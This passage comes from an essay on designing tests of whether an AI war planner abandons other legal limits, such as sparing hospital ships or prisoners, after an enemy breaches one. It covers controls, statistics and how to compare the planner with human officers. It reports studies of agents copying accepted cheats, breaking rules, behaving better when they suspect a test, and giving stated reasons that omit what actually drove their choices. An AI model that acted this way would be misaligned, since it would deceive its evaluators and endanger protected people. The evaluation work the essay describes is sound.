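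In the no-breach condition, the entry describes something routine. In each of the other five conditions, it describes one breach by Red, which kills prisoners, strikes a civilian power station, uses gas, sinks a hospital ship or crosses the neutral border. On day ten the planner proposes a plan, and the tester records which of Blue's five limits the plan would cross. Repeating this many times gives a rate for every cell of the release table. The tester then subtracts from each rate the no-breach rate for the same limit, because some planners will occasionally propose sinking a hospital ship whatever Red does.

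The five matching cells show how often the planner answers in kind. A rise in any of the other twenty is spillover. Whether spillover is a fault depends on Blue's policy. If Blue's government has decided in advance that the killing of prisoners releases the limit on power stations, the planner is following instructions when it proposes attacking them in response. If the policy is never to release the limit on prisoners, a planner that breaks that limit fails, even if it does so only after the enemy has killed prisoners.

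The test scenario has to give the planner something to gain by breaking each limit. If sinking a hospital ship would gain Blue nothing, a planner may leave it alone in every run, and the tester will learn nothing about its restraint. The tester could adjust the scenario in a trial round until the planner crosses each limit in perhaps 5% of no-breach runs. Some well-built planners will never cross a limit, because they delete forbidden options before scoring the rest. That is a good result, but it still has a margin of error. A planner that crosses a limit in none of 400 runs could have a true violation rate of up to about 0.75%, or seven or eight violations in a thousand plans.

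The tester should examine the whole planner, including the software that filters and ranks its options, and record the options that the commander never sees. Suppose the planner displays only its top five options, and a strike on a hospital ship rises from 40th place to sixth after Red kills prisoners. The displayed plans would look the same whether or not Red had killed prisoners, but if the ship were a slightly more attractive target, the strike could appear on the screen.

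### A lawful attack as a control

A breach usually does damage as well as breaking a rule. If Red destroys a Blue battalion with gas, a planner might propose striking a protected power station because Blue's position has become desperate. That planner would propose the same strike if Red had destroyed the battalion with ordinary shells. To separate the effect of military pressure from the effect of the broken rule, the tester can pair each breach with a lawful attack that does about as much damage to Blue.

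| Red's breach | Lawful attack for comparison |
|---|---|
| Guards kill 40 captured Blue soldiers | Artillery kills 40 Blue soldiers at the front |
| Missiles destroy a power station that serves only civilians | Missiles destroy a station of the same size that feeds an arms factory |
| Gas puts a battalion out of action | Shells put a battalion out of action |
| A submarine sinks a hospital ship | A submarine sinks a troopship, with equal loss of life |
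| A brigade outflanks Blue through the neutral neighbour | A brigade outflanks Blue through Red's own territory |

The pairs cannot match perfectly. Captured soldiers have already left the battle, so Blue loses less military strength when Red kills 40 prisoners than when Blue loses 40 soldiers at the front. In that row, the lawful attack therefore puts more pressure on Blue than the breach does. If the planner still drops more limits after the breach, pressure probably isn't the reason.

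Invented results for the first pair show how the control can change the conclusion.

| Blue's limit | No breach | Lawful attack | Prisoners killed | Rise over no breach | Rise over lawful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 2% | 3% | 10% | 8 points | 7 points |
| Power stations | 5% | 11% | 12% | 7 points | 1 point |
| Gas | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital ships | 3% | 4% | 11% | 8 points | 7 points |
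| Neutral border | 6% | 7% | 6% | 0 | −1 point |

Without the control, a tester would report spillover to both power stations and hospital ships. The last two columns show that the planner targets power stations whenever Blue loses soldiers, and that the limit on hospital ships is the only unrelated one that weakens because Red broke a rule. Blue would want to fix both faults. It would need to make the limit on power stations firmer in general, and to search the planner for whatever connects prisoners with hospital ships, such as a shared penalty or a summary that describes Red as lawless.

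Sensible precautions should not count as spillover. After a massacre, a planner may reasonably expect a gas attack and propose handing out masks. The tester should record such measures separately from any proposal that Blue use gas itself.

### Varying the certainty and wording of the report

Real reports of breaches are often uncertain. Payne included this uncertainty in the nuclear crises by sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, then telling that model the escalation was an accident while showing its opponent only the act. A tester can similarly keep the 40 deaths fixed and change the information given to Blue about them. The evidence could be an unconfirmed rumour, a single witness's account, or reports from two independent sources. Other versions could state that Red's government ordered the killings, or that guards acted against orders and are now on trial.

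The planner's correct response depends on Blue's rule. Suppose Blue requires two independent sources before its cabinet may release the limit on power stations. When Red reportedly strikes a civilian station, the planner should send the cabinet a request only in the version of the scenario with two sources. If it proposes hitting Red's protected stations as often after a rumour as after two-source confirmation, its test for evidence does not work. The planner should keep the unrelated limits in every version, however certain the breach.

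The tester can also ask the planner in each version how likely Red is to use gas. If the planner keeps its forecast separate from its permissions, only this estimate should change between versions.

The wording of summaries needs a separate test. The tester could give each of three groups of runs a different sentence: "Red's guards killed 40 prisoners at one camp", "Red has violated the Geneva Conventions", or "Red ignores the rules". If only the last sentence increases strikes on hospital ships, Blue can probably do more good by controlling how its staff write summaries than by retraining the model.

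Vaid's experiments suggest that such small changes can have large effects. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 96% copied it. The share fell to 68% when one added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The equivalent for Blue would be a line stating that Red's government had condemned the killings.

### Checking whether limits return

The tester can extend some runs to see whether the planner restores the limits it dropped. For example, Red might stop killing prisoners on day 11, open its camps to inspectors, and still be obeying the rule against killing prisoners on day 40, when the planner proposes another plan.

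These runs need no-breach runs of the same length for comparison, because models may become harsher over time anyway, as they did in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. Suppose that, after a breach, the planner proposes attacks on hospital ships in 11% of runs on day 10 and 6% on day 40, while the rate in no-breach runs rises from 3% to 5%. The increase attributable to the breach then falls from eight percentage points to one. Using the day-10 no-breach rate for both days would put the remaining increase at three points.

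*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines two measures that testers could use. A player retaliates if it defects in the round after its opponent defects, and forgives if it cooperates instead. The tester would apply these measures to each of the five limits separately, since a planner might quickly restore its limit on prisoners but keep proposing attacks on ships. Separating what Red says from what it does would also help. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent learns whether the other has apologised before both choose their next moves. In the war scenario, Red could apologise but continue the killings in one version, and stop them without apologising in another. A planner that restores Blue's limits only in the first version is wrongly responding to the apology rather than to whether the killings have stopped.

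The design of the simulation can determine the result if the tester is careless. In Payne's crises, the models' memory of most events faded, but the program kept major betrayals prominent however long ago they had happened. That may be realistic for human leaders, but it would make any planner look unforgiving. Giving the planner a short memory could cause the opposite error, because a vindictive planner might then look mild.

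Restarting the planner may restore limits more reliably than Red's good behaviour. When Vaid gave the second programming problem to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate after an empty record. The tester could try the same with Blue's planner on day 40, giving a new copy a fixed record of each limit instead of the full history. If the spillover disappears, restarting the planner this way would be an easy remedy.

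### How many runs the test needs

Language models give different answers to the same question, so a few runs are weak evidence. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five identical runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

Suppose the planner crosses one limit in 5% of no-breach runs and 12% of runs after an unrelated breach. The usual test statistic, *z*, divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

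*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of runs in each condition. With 200 runs, *z* is about 2.5. For a single comparison, this would pass the usual threshold of 1.96, which chance alone exceeds one time in twenty. But the tester is checking twenty cells for spillover, so a planner with no spillover would produce about one false alarm on average. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate of 5% by twenty, which raises the threshold to 3.02. The result from 200 runs is below this threshold, while 400 runs give a *z* of about 3.6, which is above it.

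Even 400 runs leave a fair chance of missing the effect, because the observed rates will vary around the true ones.

| Runs per condition | Expected *z* | Chance of passing 3.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 | about 2% |
| 200 | 2.5 | about 30% |
| 400 | 3.6 | about 70% |
| 600 | 4.4 | about 90% |

The first row is the number of runs per model in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. That many runs was enough to show that LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian targets more often than Gemini-2.5, but it would almost never reveal a seven-point rise in one cell of Blue's table. The same figures apply to the most important comparison, between a breach and its lawful counterpart.

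The test has one no-breach condition, five breach conditions and five lawful-attack conditions. At 600 runs per condition, each planner needs 6,600 runs. This is feasible if each run requires a single decision, since Jensen and colleagues collected about 47,000 short answers from each of their models. It would be much harder with full war games, of which Payne's whole tournament had 21.

The tester should spread the runs over several scenarios, or they will show only how the planner behaves in one imaginary war. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Suppose the tester runs 40 scenarios ten times each and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.1. The 400 runs then estimate an overall rate about as precisely as 210 independent runs would. The tester can regain much of the lost precision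 by running every scenario under every condition and comparing each scenario with itself. Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario as their unit of analysis for similar reasons. They also use a slightly less strict correction than the one above, applying the full penalty only to the strongest result and relaxing it for each one after that.

The tester should write down the twenty comparisons before running anything. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to try several definitions of "crossing a limit" and keep the one that gives the most striking results. Follow-up tests of certainty, wording and recovery can focus on the cells that showed spillover in the first round, but they need new runs because the largest first-round results are probably due partly to luck.

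Unreadable answers can also distort the count. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the program recorded a defection if it could not read a model's answer after one retry. If a report of a massacre made Blue's planner produce more garbled plans, a similar rule would count them as spillover. Refusals cause the opposite problem, because a model that declines to plan after reading about a massacre will appear to keep every limit. The tester should report unreadable answers and refusals separately for each condition.

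### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would in use. Researchers sometimes try to avoid this by making the setting dull. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, placed twelve models in an ordinary workplace chat, where an employee asked for help buying printer toner and the law required a certified supplier. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models. A military tester could place the breach among routine weather reports, fuel tables and repair schedules.

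A massacre in an otherwise routine log looks more like a test of ethics than an artillery attack does. The model might therefore suspect a test only in the breach condition and keep its limits there, which would hide real spillover. Subtracting the no-breach rate would not correct for this, because it removes only the caution that the conditions share. To check for the problem, the tester can ask a separate copy of the model to judge whether each log comes from an exercise. If the copy labels breach logs as exercises more often than lawful ones, both sets need rewriting.

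Presenting the task openly as a game avoids refusals, but a model may recommend actions in a game that it would not recommend to a real headquarters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* framed the decision as a move in an academic game, and all nine models took part. Running the test both as a game and as a real planning task would show how much the framing changes a model's recommendations.

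### Stated reasons and real causes

Reading a planner's explanations can't replace counting its choices. A planner may write that Red's crimes have freed Blue from the rules, but that reason may not have produced its choice. Payne tried to tie reasons to choices by making each model write its assessment first and then explain how its action fitted its forecast. That order doesn't establish that the assessment led to the action. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its position as deteriorating but continued to choose restraint.

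A model's explanations can also leave things out. Das and Dube examined the model's internal activity and found signs of concepts such as exploitation well before the model wrote about them, as well as signs of some it never wrote about. But Okamoto and colleagues found that the model's reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so the text often indicates what the model detected.

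Changing one fact and counting the results gives better evidence about causes than the planner's own explanations do. Vaid makes this argument about the cheating agents, which often said they copied a cheat because it had been accepted. The stronger evidence came from showing agents the identical cheat with a different label. For Blue's planner, the equivalent is the difference in results between the breach and the lawful attack. The explanations still help the tester choose what to change next. If the planner keeps citing Red's contempt for the law, the tester can remove that phrase from the summaries and see whether the rates fall.

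### Prompts that suggest the answer

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* used a menu of 30 actions, half of them military strikes, and acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. A test of whether one broken limit releases others is even easier to bias. If the tester tells the model that Red has killed prisoners and then asks how Blue should respond, the model will naturally plan a response to the killings. The tester should instead ask for the next day's plan, using the same words in every condition. Every condition should also offer the same actions in random order, including plenty that are lawful and useful.

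Small differences in presentation that have nothing to do with the enemy can change results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* recommends varying such details deliberately. Its prisoner's dilemma keeps the payoffs fixed and changes the player's persona, the framing of the instructions and the format in which the model receives its memory of earlier rounds. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike made three of their eight models choose nuclear options more often. If Blue's planner shows spillover under one phrasing and none under five others, the spillover may be mostly due to that phrasing, but Blue would still need to know about it if its staff write that way.

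A fixed menu can also exclude good answers. Jensen and colleagues reran some of their questions with "none of the above" as an option. Blue's tester could let the planner write its own plan in a sample of runs. Lawyers who do not know which condition each run tested could then mark which limits the plan crosses.

### Comparing the planner with human officers

Human staff officers might show a spillover larger than seven points. The surveys of public opinion on retaliation did not measure spillover, so they cannot show whether officers would do worse than the AI planner.

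In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that models can be more aggressive, depending on the scenario. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) similarly bases its repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment on an earlier human study so that it can compare cooperation rates between the two. Blue's test would likewise need officers to read the same nine days of reports and choose from the same options.

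Few armed forces could find enough officers for eleven conditions. A smaller study could use one pair chosen in advance, such as the killing of prisoners and the matching artillery attack, and measure only proposals to attack hospital ships. With a single comparison, the threshold returns to 1.96, and about 250 officers in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 12%. Each officer should see only one version, because someone who reads both will probably guess the study's purpose.

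The officers' results would show whether the planner makes spillover more or less common than it already is, but not how much spillover is acceptable. If 8% of officers and 4% of the planner's runs propose sinking a hospital ship after a massacre of prisoners, the planner does better than the officers but still proposes a war crime in one run out of 25. The most useful part of the study might be a third group, in which officers receive the planner's suggestions and make the final choice, since governments say they intend to use these systems that way. If those officers approve attacks that officers working alone would have rejected, having an officer make the final choice is not the safeguard that Blue is counting on.
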